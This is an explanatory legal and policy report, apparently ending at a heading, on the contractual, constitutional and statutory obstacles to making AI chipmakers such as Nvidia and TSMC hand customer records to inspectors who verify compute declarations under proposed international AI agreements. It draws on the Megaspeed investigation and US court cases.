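# Legal and commercial obstacles to compelling chipmakers to share customer records with inspectors

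## What customer records do chipmakers keep, and why would inspectors want them?

Companies train and run AI models on specialised processors called AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Because so few companies make these chips, several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by tracking the chips. No such agreement exists yet. Under these proposals, each state would formally declare to an international body which chips it holds, and inspectors would check the declaration. A state could cheat by leaving some chips out, so inspectors would need evidence from somebody other than that state.

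The companies that sold the chips hold such evidence. Their customer records (orders, invoices, shipping papers and checks on end users) show who bought chips, how many, when, and where they were to be delivered. Most of the practical problems with these records arise because the end user, the organisation that finally runs the chips, is often not the company that received the invoice.

### One chip's path to its end user

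Some chipmakers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, design chips and sell them. Others, such as TSMC and Samsung, are foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. For example, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and bills Nvidia for them. An inspector could learn from TSMC's books roughly how many of these chips were made, and so the maximum number that anyone could later sell, but the only customer listed for them would be Nvidia.

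Some end users buy chips directly from Nvidia, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Others buy from server builders such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which install the chips in finished machines, or through distributors and resellers. There are only a few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to end users and usually work through resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

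Every sale in the supply chain leaves both parties with a purchase order and an invoice. An exporter may also hold an export licence and an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. The carrier has tracking data and an air waybill or bill of lading, which describes the cargo and names the parties. The warehouse or data centre that takes delivery has inventory logs and receiving reports.

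Each company's records mostly cover only the companies it buys from and sells to. On the longest route, Nvidia invoices a server builder, which invoices a distributor, which invoices a reseller, and only the reseller's invoice names the end user. Shipping papers are also spread across several companies. In November 2026, after the United States began to require export licences for advanced chips bound for several Southeast Asian countries, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026). Nvidia had to instruct its partners because they ship the finished machines, and an inspector who wanted the delivery papers would probably have to ask them too.

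The US government already receives some of this information. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the shipment's details electronically. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can read those filings, as can the customs service and the Census Bureau, but the public cannot. But the filings add up shipments over time and do not show what is in a given building today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the ordinary US record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs. BIS requires them only from data-centre operators it has approved in advance under a special programme.

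### Why the published accounts are not enough

Listed companies publish their revenue by region. Nvidia's accounts are a good test of whether inspectors could work from these figures, because Nvidia has published the same year's sales sorted in two ways.

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, breaks down revenue by where customers were billed. Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18% of the total, up from $2.3 billion two years earlier. According to a footnote, shipments to Singapore were under 2% of revenue because customers used Singapore "to centralize invoicing". These figures imply that at least $21 billion of goods billed in Singapore went elsewhere, but the footnote does not give the destinations.

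Addresses can differ for innocent reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that technology companies put their billing and purchasing entities in Singapore because of its tax treaties (IANS, *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia*, 2026). A cloud company may also pay from one country for chips that go first to a server factory in a second and then to a data centre in a third. But a buyer who plans to pass the chips on illegally could have the same paperwork. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang testified at the same hearing that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

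Nvidia then changed the sorting. In the quarter to July 2025 it reported $10.2 billion from Singapore, 22% of revenue, and in the next quarter's report the Singapore line had gone, as Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, recounts. Nvidia now sorts by the location of the customer's headquarters, which it considers "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue", in the words of Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts. The note also recasts the earlier years, so the two methods can stand side by side for fiscal 2025 (in billions of dollars):

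| | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no separate line |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

Both columns cover the same sales, yet China's share differs by $7.9 billion. Companies headquartered in China must therefore have had at least that much invoiced outside China. Neither column shows whether the chips ended up in China, in Chinese-owned data centres abroad or with some other party. Nvidia cautions that under the new method, as under the old one, the end customer and the shipping location may be different.

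At the December hearing, Senator Angela Alsobrooks put the 22% figure to Huang, who replied that Nvidia had changed its disclosure to clear up this confusion. When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester objected that 22% of revenue was significant, Huang answered, "It has never been 22 percent." Nvidia had reported 22% by billing location, but Huang seems to have been talking about where the products go. Nvidia has never sorted sales by destination in its tables of revenue by region.

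The change also raised suspicion because it came soon after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over chips that may have gone to China. Shiva Rajgopal, a professor of accounting at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that it is impossible to tell from public information alone whether the two events are connected.

The accounts have other gaps that no change of method would fill. They report revenue in dollars and include networking gear, gaming cards and automotive products as well as AI chips, so nobody can convert the figures into a count of chips. They also leave out customers' names, including those of the three direct customers that accounted for more than half of Nvidia's revenue (21%, 17% and 16%) in the three months to April 2026.

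One estimate suggests that Nvidia's internal records go further than its invoices. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. It could hardly make that estimate without some information about its customers' customers. An outsider cannot judge how good that information is or what it contains on the other 24%.

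### Testing a declaration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state declares 90,000 AI chips but sellers' records show 100,000 sold to buyers there. The gap of 10,000 gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it is not yet evidence of cheating, because many things can happen to a chip between its sale and the declaration.

Perhaps 4,000 of the chips went to a reseller who exported them again, 2,500 broke down and were scrapped, and 2,000 arrived after the state took its count. Some of the remaining 1,500 might be double counted, since one chip can appear both in Nvidia's sale to a server builder and in the server builder's sale to a data centre. Others might sit in small clusters that the agreement does not require anyone to declare. The inspectors would ask for evidence of each explanation, such as export filings, scrapping certificates, delivery receipts, or records showing the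 same serial number twice, and then see how many chips were still unaccounted for.

Inspectors can misjudge where chips went if they count sales by billing address instead of shipping address. An inspector who sorted Nvidia's fiscal 2025 sales by billing address would have credited Singapore with more than nine times what it received, and might have accused it of hiding most of the chips.

A match between the two totals would not clear the state either, because smuggled chips enter the records as sales to some other country. The number of smuggled chips may be large. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100 chips have already been smuggled into China. People also forge documents, and sometimes fake the equipment itself. In a 2026 indictment,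 US prosecutors alleged that three men connected with Supermicro had used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the case, rate document checks as low in effectiveness and expect them to be enough on their own only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication.

A state with an intelligence service is presumably not such an opponent. But the low rating applies to documents used alone, and visits to data centres also depend on documents, because inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they already have a list of the chips that should be there.

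### Proposals that rely on sellers' records

The most explicit plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban very large training runs and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a monitored facility. Owners would have to report their clusters. To find unreported ones, authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server builders, and check the buyers against the reports. Scher and colleagues argue that this would help even against a secret state project, which will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

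A small discrepancy could matter, because by their figures a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days. The 1,500 unexplained chips in the invented example would need about eight days if they were all H100s in one place.

Each state's own authorities would see complete records, while international inspectors "could conduct spot checks on limited samples of sales data". Scher and colleagues rate tracing sales as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 chips, but for the domestic search only from about 1,000 chips upwards. This is a little odd, since the international inspectors would see only samples.

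The draft covers confidentiality only briefly. Scher and colleagues concede in their introduction that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Their treaty body would have an information division that avoids collecting sensitive material where possible and keeps the rest in strict confidence, but that provision is mainly meant to avoid exposing states' intelligence sources. They also quote the rule forbidding International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) staff to disclose industrial secrets. Apart from the spot checks, the passage on sales records includes no way to protect customers' names, and it doesn't discuss what chipmakers have promised their customers.

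Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would use chipmakers' records, along with any registries that governments keep, to take a "census" of AI chips already in use. They propose equipping future chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing, but existing chips have no such processor. They expect the census to achieve high coverage without much difficulty, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, keep them in a limited number of large data centres and must already keep records for export control. After the census, a registry would show who owns each chip, and inspectors would make random visits to check that the owner still has it.

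Aarne and Petrie do not discuss commercial confidentiality in the census passage. Where they discuss leaks elsewhere in their treatment of tracking, their concern is that cameras in data centres must not reveal what the chips are computing. They do warn that governments may be able to press companies under their jurisdiction to falsify customer records. A foreign seller's invoices are useful to inspectors mainly because the buyer's government does not control the seller. If China declared chips that it had bought from Huawei, Huawei's records would be much weaker evidence than Nvidia's records of sales to China. Nvidia's records would be similarly weak evidence for chips declared by the United States.

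Other plans assume similar access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a global registry of computing hardware, a documented chain of custody for each chip and identity checks on buyers. Avellar and Grunewald write about US export controls but suggest that their methods could also serve a future AI agreement. They consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip, so they would trace a random sample from the manufacturer to the final facility. They add that even this may be impractical once a foreign company owns the chips, unless its government cooperates.

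### Who asks, and with what power

How readily a chipmaker can hand over records depends on who asks for them and what happens if it refuses. It may lawfully refuse a voluntary request. On 2 December 2026 the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and the Senate Banking Committee wrote to Nvidia asking for a list of its customers in Singapore, the revenue from each, and the countries where the chips ended up. Nvidia's published accounts leave out most of this information. The senators set a deadline of 14 December, but the letter carried no penalty for missing it. At the hearing the next day the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked for a full accounting of Nvidia's sales and shipments to Southeast Asia, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to supply one, IANS reported.

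A compulsory order, by contrast, carries penalties for refusal. It may be a subpoena, a demand under a statute, or a standing rule requiring companies to report their sales. One state issues it under its own law, and a national inspector, such as a BIS agent, reads the response.

A treaty would bind states rather than chipmakers, so each state would have to pass a law requiring its companies to give the data to a national authority, which forwards declarations to the treaty body, or to open their books to international inspectors, who work for that body. In practice, the chipmaker would usually receive another compulsory order. But the people reading its records would include foreigners, some of them perhaps citizens of a country whose chipmakers compete with it.

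Five bodies of law can obstruct disclosure, and their effect depends on whether the records are requested, ordered or required by treaty. Confidentiality clauses in sales contracts may forbid a chipmaker to reveal its dealings with a customer. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, which can include customer lists. Antitrust law limits what competing companies may learn about each other's customers, prices and volumes, even when they share the data for a public purpose. Data-protection law may apply because invoices and end-user checks contain people's names and contact details. Finally, a state's power to compel disclosure mostly stops at its borders. Abroad, a company may break the law by complying if the country has a blocking statute, which prohibits giving certain information to foreign authorities.

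## What can governments already order a chipmaker to hand over?

Nvidia and AMD are American companies, so US law largely determines which of their customer records a government can obtain. American officials can make six kinds of demand, two of which start out as mere requests:

| Demand | Who makes it | For what purpose | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for export records | BIS | Enforcing export controls | Usually a subpoena |
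| BIS subpoena | BIS | Enforcing export controls | A court order, then punishment for contempt if the company disobeys it |
| Grand-jury subpoena | Federal prosecutors | Investigating a suspected crime | Punishment for contempt of court |
| Letter from members of Congress | Any member | Oversight or new legislation | Nothing in law |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee, often through its chair | Oversight or new legislation | Up to a year in jail, if the Justice Department prosecutes |
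| Mandatory industry survey | BIS | Studying whether industry can support national defence | A subpoena; for wilful refusal, a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both |

These purposes do not include checking a state's declaration under an international agreement. An official who wanted customer records for such a check would have to justify the demand under an existing purpose or ask Congress to add a new one.

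### Export records

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, require companies to keep the papers from their export transactions for five years, including contracts, invoices, correspondence and shipping documents. Part 758 of the regulations authorises BIS to check an exporter's purchase orders, invoices and end-use statements against its licence, though Avellar and Grunewald consider it unclear how systematically BIS does so.

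When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants records from a company in the United States, its agents normally begin by encouraging the company to cooperate voluntarily, as described in *Producing and inspecting records* (section 762.7 of the regulations). If the company does not, BIS can issue a subpoena, and if the company ignores the subpoena, the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls requires the court to give the company notice and a hearing first, so a chipmaker can put its objections to a judge before it risks punishment for contempt.

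Few chipmakers would want to go that far. BIS also decides on their export licences, and a company that breaks the regulations can lose its right to export, so even a first, polite request puts some pressure on them.

The main gap is domestic sales. When an American server builder sells to a data centre in Texas, nothing is exported, so the record-keeping rules mostly do not apply. This gap matters little for export control, but it would be serious under an international agreement, because inspectors would need those records to check the declaration made by the United States, which probably has more AI chips than any other country.

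### Prosecutors and Congress

A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to charge somebody with a federal crime. In practice, prosecutors issue its subpoenas, and they do not need a judge's approval first. A company can object, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a judge should enforce a subpoena challenged as irrelevant unless there is no reasonable possibility that the documents will yield relevant information. One subpoena can therefore obtain years of invoices. Secrecy rules restrict who may see the records, however, so international inspectors could not expect much from this source.

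Congressional committees can also subpoena records, but the senior minority member generally cannot do so alone. If a company refuses, the full House or Senate has to vote to refer the matter to the Justice Department. The department then decides whether to prosecute, so the threat of prosecution is weaker when the administration sides with the company.

The threat of a subpoena is often enough to get answers. In November 2026 the chairs of three House committees asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear before them, and one of them, John Moolenaar, said they would subpoena Huang if they could not agree on a date (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Huang answered questions behind closed doors on 1 December.

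Members of Congress can also obtain records without going to the company, but only those the Commerce Department has already collected. Under the same *Enforcement* section of the U.S. Code, the department must give a committee with jurisdiction any export-control information it holds if the chair or the senior minority member asks. The committee may not reveal confidential material unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national interest.

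### Industry surveys

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its broadest power under section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which entitles the president to obtain information from "any person" to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS uses this power to send compulsory questionnaires. In a 2025 notice, it expected about 28,000 respondents, who would each need 8 to 14 hours to reply. Most surveys cover topics including supply chains, finances and export controls, according to a Department of Commerce notice.

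These surveys can ask for customers by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* gives the example of a request for every customer that orders "widget A", which the company should answer by listing those customers and no others. The bureau treats a reply as inadequate if it gives totals where the survey asked for specifics. A company must answer even if it has promised its customers secrecy. Extensions are generally for no more than two weeks. In 2021 the Commerce Department used a voluntary questionnaire to ask chip companies about their supply chains, although it could have compelled them to answer.

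A survey could cover American buyers as well as foreign ones, because section 705 does not require an export, so it might produce something close to the list international inspectors would want. The $10,000 fine is trivial for a company of Nvidia's size, but its executives would presumably take the possibility of prison or a contempt ruling more seriously.

BIS must define the scope and purpose of each survey beforehand, and it may not ask for data it can already get from another authoritative source. A survey also covers one period, whereas inspectors would need to follow sales as they happen. BIS could perhaps justify a study of where AI chips go as a study of the industrial base, but it would have more trouble justifying a permanent system for checking declarations. It could show survey answers to outsiders only after deciding that keeping them secret was contrary to the interest of national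 defence.

The power also outlasts the rest of the Act by two years, so a lapse in Congress would not end it at once.

### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025, involved most of these demands. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, which covered chips that had passed through server builders or distributors. The statement describes this as a request and mentions no subpoena. It does not state whether Nvidia supplied everything or how long it took.

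In June 2025 Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law-enforcement officers visited Megaspeed to check how it was using the chips, and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang).

What happened next is in dispute. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the investigators by email that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. A Commerce official told the *New York Times* that the agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the *Times* report. Late in 2025 the Commerce investigators stopped work at the request of the Justice Department, which took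 over the case.

Another account alleges that officials restricted the inquiry directly. After Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, investigators were told to clear any contact with Nvidia through him, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). The Commerce Department has not said who gave the instructions. In a letter of 11 November 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve all records of the August 2025 correspondence and of the call, which reportedly concerned Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive. They did not ask for the records to be handed over.

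The department denies any impropriety, and a spokesperson told Reuters that "BIS conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). Nvidia said it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance, as an American company would. Megaspeed said it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

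The two departments issued their joint statement on 16 November, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. They wrote that the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 visit, but they did not mention Nvidia's contact with the investigators. A week later, 17 months after the visit, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars it from buying US-made semiconductors (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*).

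At the start of December, the press reported that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia. According to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026), the department did so "in recent weeks" and wanted Nvidia as a witness rather than a suspect. Prosecutors were asking about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers. These were probably grand-jury subpoenas, since prosecutors issued them in a criminal investigation. Nvidia told reporters that it cooperates with all government requests for information.

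In their letter of 2 December, the Democratic senators gave Nvidia until 14 December to list its Singapore customers. They also asked for the main contact at each one and a breakdown by product of what Megaspeed had bought, according to the text from the Senate Finance Committee. The senators signed as "Ranking Members and incoming Chairs" because their party takes control of the Senate in January 2027. If Nvidia does not answer, they will soon be in a much better position to obtain a subpoena.

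### How much did Megaspeed buy?

After two years of investigation, published figures for Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware still differ by a factor of almost three. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren and Coons wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips since June 2024. The Senate Finance Committee letter gives a figure of nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025. *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), AsiaOne's version of a Reuters report, gives $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls on China but does not state the period.

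The different dates are unlikely to explain the gap. The $4.8 billion figure starts three months later than the $12 billion figure and has no end date. If both figures were exact and measured the same thing, Megaspeed would have bought about $7 billion of chips between March and May 2024, equal to 30% of everything Nvidia billed in Singapore in all of fiscal 2025.

The figures more likely measure different things. "More than $4.8 billion" is a minimum, and it may leave out some chips that reached Megaspeed through other companies. Contracts may include hardware that the seller never delivered. Someone with the invoices and delivery papers of Nvidia and its server builders could probably check this, but an outsider cannot. An inspector who compared a state's declaration with the wrong figure could be off by billions of dollars' worth of chips.

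### When officials hold back

The law gave Commerce the power to get Nvidia's records, and it asked for them in May 2025. The later dispute is about whether officials then let Nvidia influence the investigation.

There may be an innocent explanation. Companies often talk to agents about cases that involve them, and people familiar with this case told the *Times* that the government moved it to the Justice Department to avoid any appearance of undue influence, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Prosecutors can also use grand-jury subpoenas and bring charges. But even on this account, an email from a chipmaker's lawyer was enough to stop work at the agency that knew the case best, whether or not Nvidia intended that.

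Most of the powers in the table are discretionary. A BIS official, prosecutor or committee chair may issue a subpoena but does not have to. The people best placed to push for disclosure in November 2026 were opposition members of Congress, who could request documents by letter but not compel their release. House Democrats, for example, had asked the Commerce Secretary for documents on Nvidia's contacts by 1 December.

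An international agreement would have this problem too. If BIS became the American national authority, other states would have to trust it to press Nvidia for complete records, even if the president were publicly defending Nvidia's chief executive, as Donald Trump did in November 2026. American officials would have the same worry about China's national authority and Huawei. Requiring every chipmaker to report its sales on fixed dates would give officials less discretion to go easy on a company.

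### Standing reports

Avellar and Grunewald note that US law already requires foundries to send BIS quarterly reports with identity checks on certain chip designers they supply. But those reports cover the designers, and inspectors would want to know who bought the finished chips.

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a law requiring companies to track AI chips or report who buys them. The Chip Security Act had come closest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips carry or come with a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be a facility inspection, a company attestation or a signal that reveals the chip's location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads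 the March text to mean that any one of these would be enough and that the department would choose.

Supporters were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, where it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia did not comment.

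The Act would help inspectors check whether a known chip is still where it should be, but it would not give them a list of buyers or cover chips that stay in the United States.

### What the Constitution allows

A law requiring a list of buyers would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as individuals. The most relevant Supreme Court case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details such as each guest's name, address and method of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months.

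The Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to show the register on demand. It held that an owner must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. The Court did not object to the duty to keep the register, and it suggested that police could use an administrative subpoena, which an officer can issue without a judge's approval. Police who feared that the owner would tamper with the register could guard it until a decision came.

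BIS's procedure for American companies easily meets the standard in this ruling, because a chipmaker that objects to a subpoena gets a hearing. A rule that let inspectors walk into Nvidia's offices and read its customer orders on the spot, and fined the company for refusing, would be much more like the Los Angeles rule.

The government might reply that selling AI chips is a "closely regulated" business, for which the Court allows inspections without a warrant or prior review if the rules are sufficiently clear and limited. But the majority in *Patel* noted that the Court had recognised only four such industries, and refused to add hotels to the list: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Chips are a better candidate than hotels, because advanced ones need export licences and the government regards them as a matter of national security. But a court could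 go either way, because a company needs no special licence to sell chips inside the United States.

*Airbnb v. New York City* (2019) is closer to the case of a sales registry than *Patel* is, because it concerned a law that made companies send records in, rather than show them to officers who asked. New York wanted to find apartments that owners were illegally running as hotels, so it ordered booking platforms to report every month on all their rentals in the city, including the hosts' names and addresses. A federal district judge, Paul Engelmayer, blocked the law before it took effect. He found that it was probably an unreasonable search because it demanded data every month about nearly every host, whether or not the city had reason to suspect them. He also accepted that the platforms had their own interest in keeping customer data private, partly because competitors could use it.

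This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it. The city and Airbnb settled in 2020 on a narrower law with quarterly reports, so no higher court decided the question.

The Supreme Court also sided with the government in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), upholding rules that made banks report cash transactions above $10,000 even when there was no suspicion about the customer. It accepted reports on money crossing the border more readily still, because the government's powers are wider there. The same reasoning about the border would support a rule on chip exports, but not one on domestic sales.

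Suppose Congress required chipmakers to report each quarter the buyer, quantity and destination of every sale of more than 100 advanced AI chips. Like the New York law, this rule would cover customers who aren't suspected of anything and reveal information valuable to competitors. But it would cover far fewer customers, mostly companies, require only a few facts about each, and serve a more important purpose than enforcing a city's housing rules. Courts would probably uphold it, especially if a chipmaker could challenge it before paying a fine. Permanent access to a chipmaker's whole order system would be much harder to defend, because it would expose every customer and every price whether or not inspectors needed that information.

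The government could avoid part of the problem by making reports a condition of an export licence, because a company that accepts the condition has agreed to the reports. It already does this for some data-centre operators. Such a condition would again leave out domestic sales.

A treaty would not remove constitutional limits on government searches. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution. So if Nvidia objected to a surprise search of its sales records by international inspectors, the US government would probably need a warrant or some other review by a judge before it could force the company to let them in.

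## Do confidentiality clauses with customers block disclosure?

Chipmakers often promise their customers confidentiality, and in 2021 Samsung cited that promise when it declined to tell the US government who its customers were. A government order to disclose usually overrides such a promise, but a voluntary request does not.

### What the clauses cover

A confidentiality clause normally specifies which information is confidential, forbids the recipient from sharing it, and lists exceptions. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, but companies listed in the United States must publish some of the most important ones, with sensitive passages blacked out.

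In AMD's *Wafer Supply Agreement* (2009), for example, the foundry now called GlobalFoundries agreed to make AMD's processors. The agreement's confidentiality clause covers "proprietary or nonpublic information" that one party gives another in connection with the agreement, if it is marked as confidential or the circumstances reasonably indicate that it is. AMD's orders and forecasts would almost certainly qualify. The duty of secrecy lasts until five years after the disclosure or two years after the contract ends, whichever is later, so if inspectors asked for several years of sales records, most would still be covered.

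The definition is less clear about documents the foundry writes itself, such as invoices. The foundry could argue these are its own information, not something AMD disclosed. But an invoice repeats what the customer ordered, and few foundries would want to rely on this argument in court.

Many clauses also cover the customer's name. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the US industry's trade body, told the Commerce Department that companies are "often contractually obligated to safeguard" customer identities. Sellers of AI hardware can also keep quantities confidential. Cerebras, which builds AI computers around its own chips, included a *Purchase Order (Commercial)* in its securities filings with the number of computers blacked out.

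A seller may also have a duty of confidentiality to its supplier. Nvidia's standard partner network terms make everything it tells partners under the programme confidential, and partners may not share it with third parties unless the terms allow it. A reseller might therefore be free to show inspectors its customer's order but not what Nvidia had told it about prices or supply.

### When the law requires disclosure

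AMD's contract lifts the duty of secrecy when a party has to disclose information under "a governmental order or decree or other legal requirement". That party must promptly tell the other side before disclosing anything. If asked, it must also help keep the information confidential, for instance by seeking a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the documents.

A BIS subpoena fits this wording, and so would a statute requiring chipmakers to report their sales every quarter. A letter from members of Congress does not, because the company may lawfully ignore it. If Nvidia's sales contracts have similar clauses, the company would need a subpoena or its customers' consent to share their records. Neither the Democratic senators' letter of December 2026 nor Jensen Huang's promise to give the Banking Committee a full accounting would be enough.

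Customers' consent to disclosure may be easier to get than expected, because a customer that put the chips where it said it would has little to fear from an inspector. A refusal would also be useful information. A chipmaker could write permission into future sales contracts, but for past sales it would have to ask each customer, and some resellers may no longer exist.

A company bound by a confidentiality clause can also ask for a subpoena. Lawyers call this a "friendly subpoena" because the company is willing to cooperate but wants an order it can show its customers. A chipmaker with a strict clause therefore has good reason to ask for one when BIS makes its usual informal request.

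Some contracts lack the exception. The 2005 *Master Semiconductor Foundry and Technology Transfer Agreement* between TSMC and Spansion, an American maker of memory chips, exempts five kinds of information from the duty of secrecy, such as information that is already public, but not information that a government has ordered a party to disclose. TSMC could probably still obey a valid order, because courts do not generally let a private promise of secrecy defeat a subpoena, the contract obliges both companies to comply with applicable laws, and the Defense Production Act shields companies that obey orders under it. But TSMC would have to defend the disclosure on those grounds if the customer objected, whereas GlobalFoundries could cite the exception in its contract.

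A chipmaker's duty to warn a customer before disclosing its records may be a bigger problem for inspectors than the duty to keep those records secret. GlobalFoundries' *Materials Supply Agreement* with Soitec, a French supplier of specialised silicon wafers, requires written notice of the "nature and reasons" before any disclosure, even one the law requires. A similar notice to a customer suspected of diverting chips would give it time to move the chips.

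Regular reporting largely avoids the problem, since all customers would know from the start that the seller reports their purchases. For a particular investigation, a law could forbid the seller to warn the customer. US law already bars banks from telling a customer that they have reported a suspicious transaction.

### Which government's law counts?

The exception in AMD's contract covers disclosures required by a "governmental order" without specifying which government. Read literally, that includes an order from China as well as one from the United States. But a demand from a state with no power over the company arguably does not require disclosure, so the exception may not cover it.

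Suppose the Chinese government told an American chipmaker to list its customers in Texas. If the chipmaker had no staff, assets or sales in China, it could ignore the demand, so a customer could fairly call any disclosure voluntary. If the chipmaker had a Chinese subsidiary that faced fines, it would have a much better claim to the exception, but customers in Texas might still argue that the order covered only the subsidiary's own records.

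International inspectors are in a weaker position than either government, because a treaty alone would not oblige the chipmaker to answer them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts, although the United States had agreed by treaty to comply with such judgments. Congress has to pass a law before American courts can enforce a treaty, unless the treaty is meant to take effect directly. A letter from an international inspector to Nvidia would therefore probably count as a request for voluntary disclosure, even if the United States had ratified the agreement.

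A national law carrying out the agreement would turn such a letter into a legal requirement. Companies could also permit disclosure in new contracts. Some wafer contracts already define applicable law broadly enough to include foreign statutes and treaties.

The risk to a chipmaker of wrongly disclosing customer records depends on the contract. In AMD's, both sides give up any claim to lost profits or indirect damages, and neither can end the agreement just because the other broke it. A customer whose orders were disclosed might get a court to forbid further disclosure, but it would struggle to recover much money.

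TSMC accepted more risk in its contract with Spansion, which caps most claims at $10 million and excludes lost profits, but applies neither limit to breaches of confidentiality. Spansion could also terminate the contract if TSMC failed to fix a serious breach within 45 days of written notice, which seems hard to do once a secret has been disclosed. But a company that wrongly refuses a valid order may be punished for contempt. When the law is unclear, the sensible course for a chipmaker is to wait for a clearer order or ask a court, and either would delay inspectors.

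### The 2021 questionnaire

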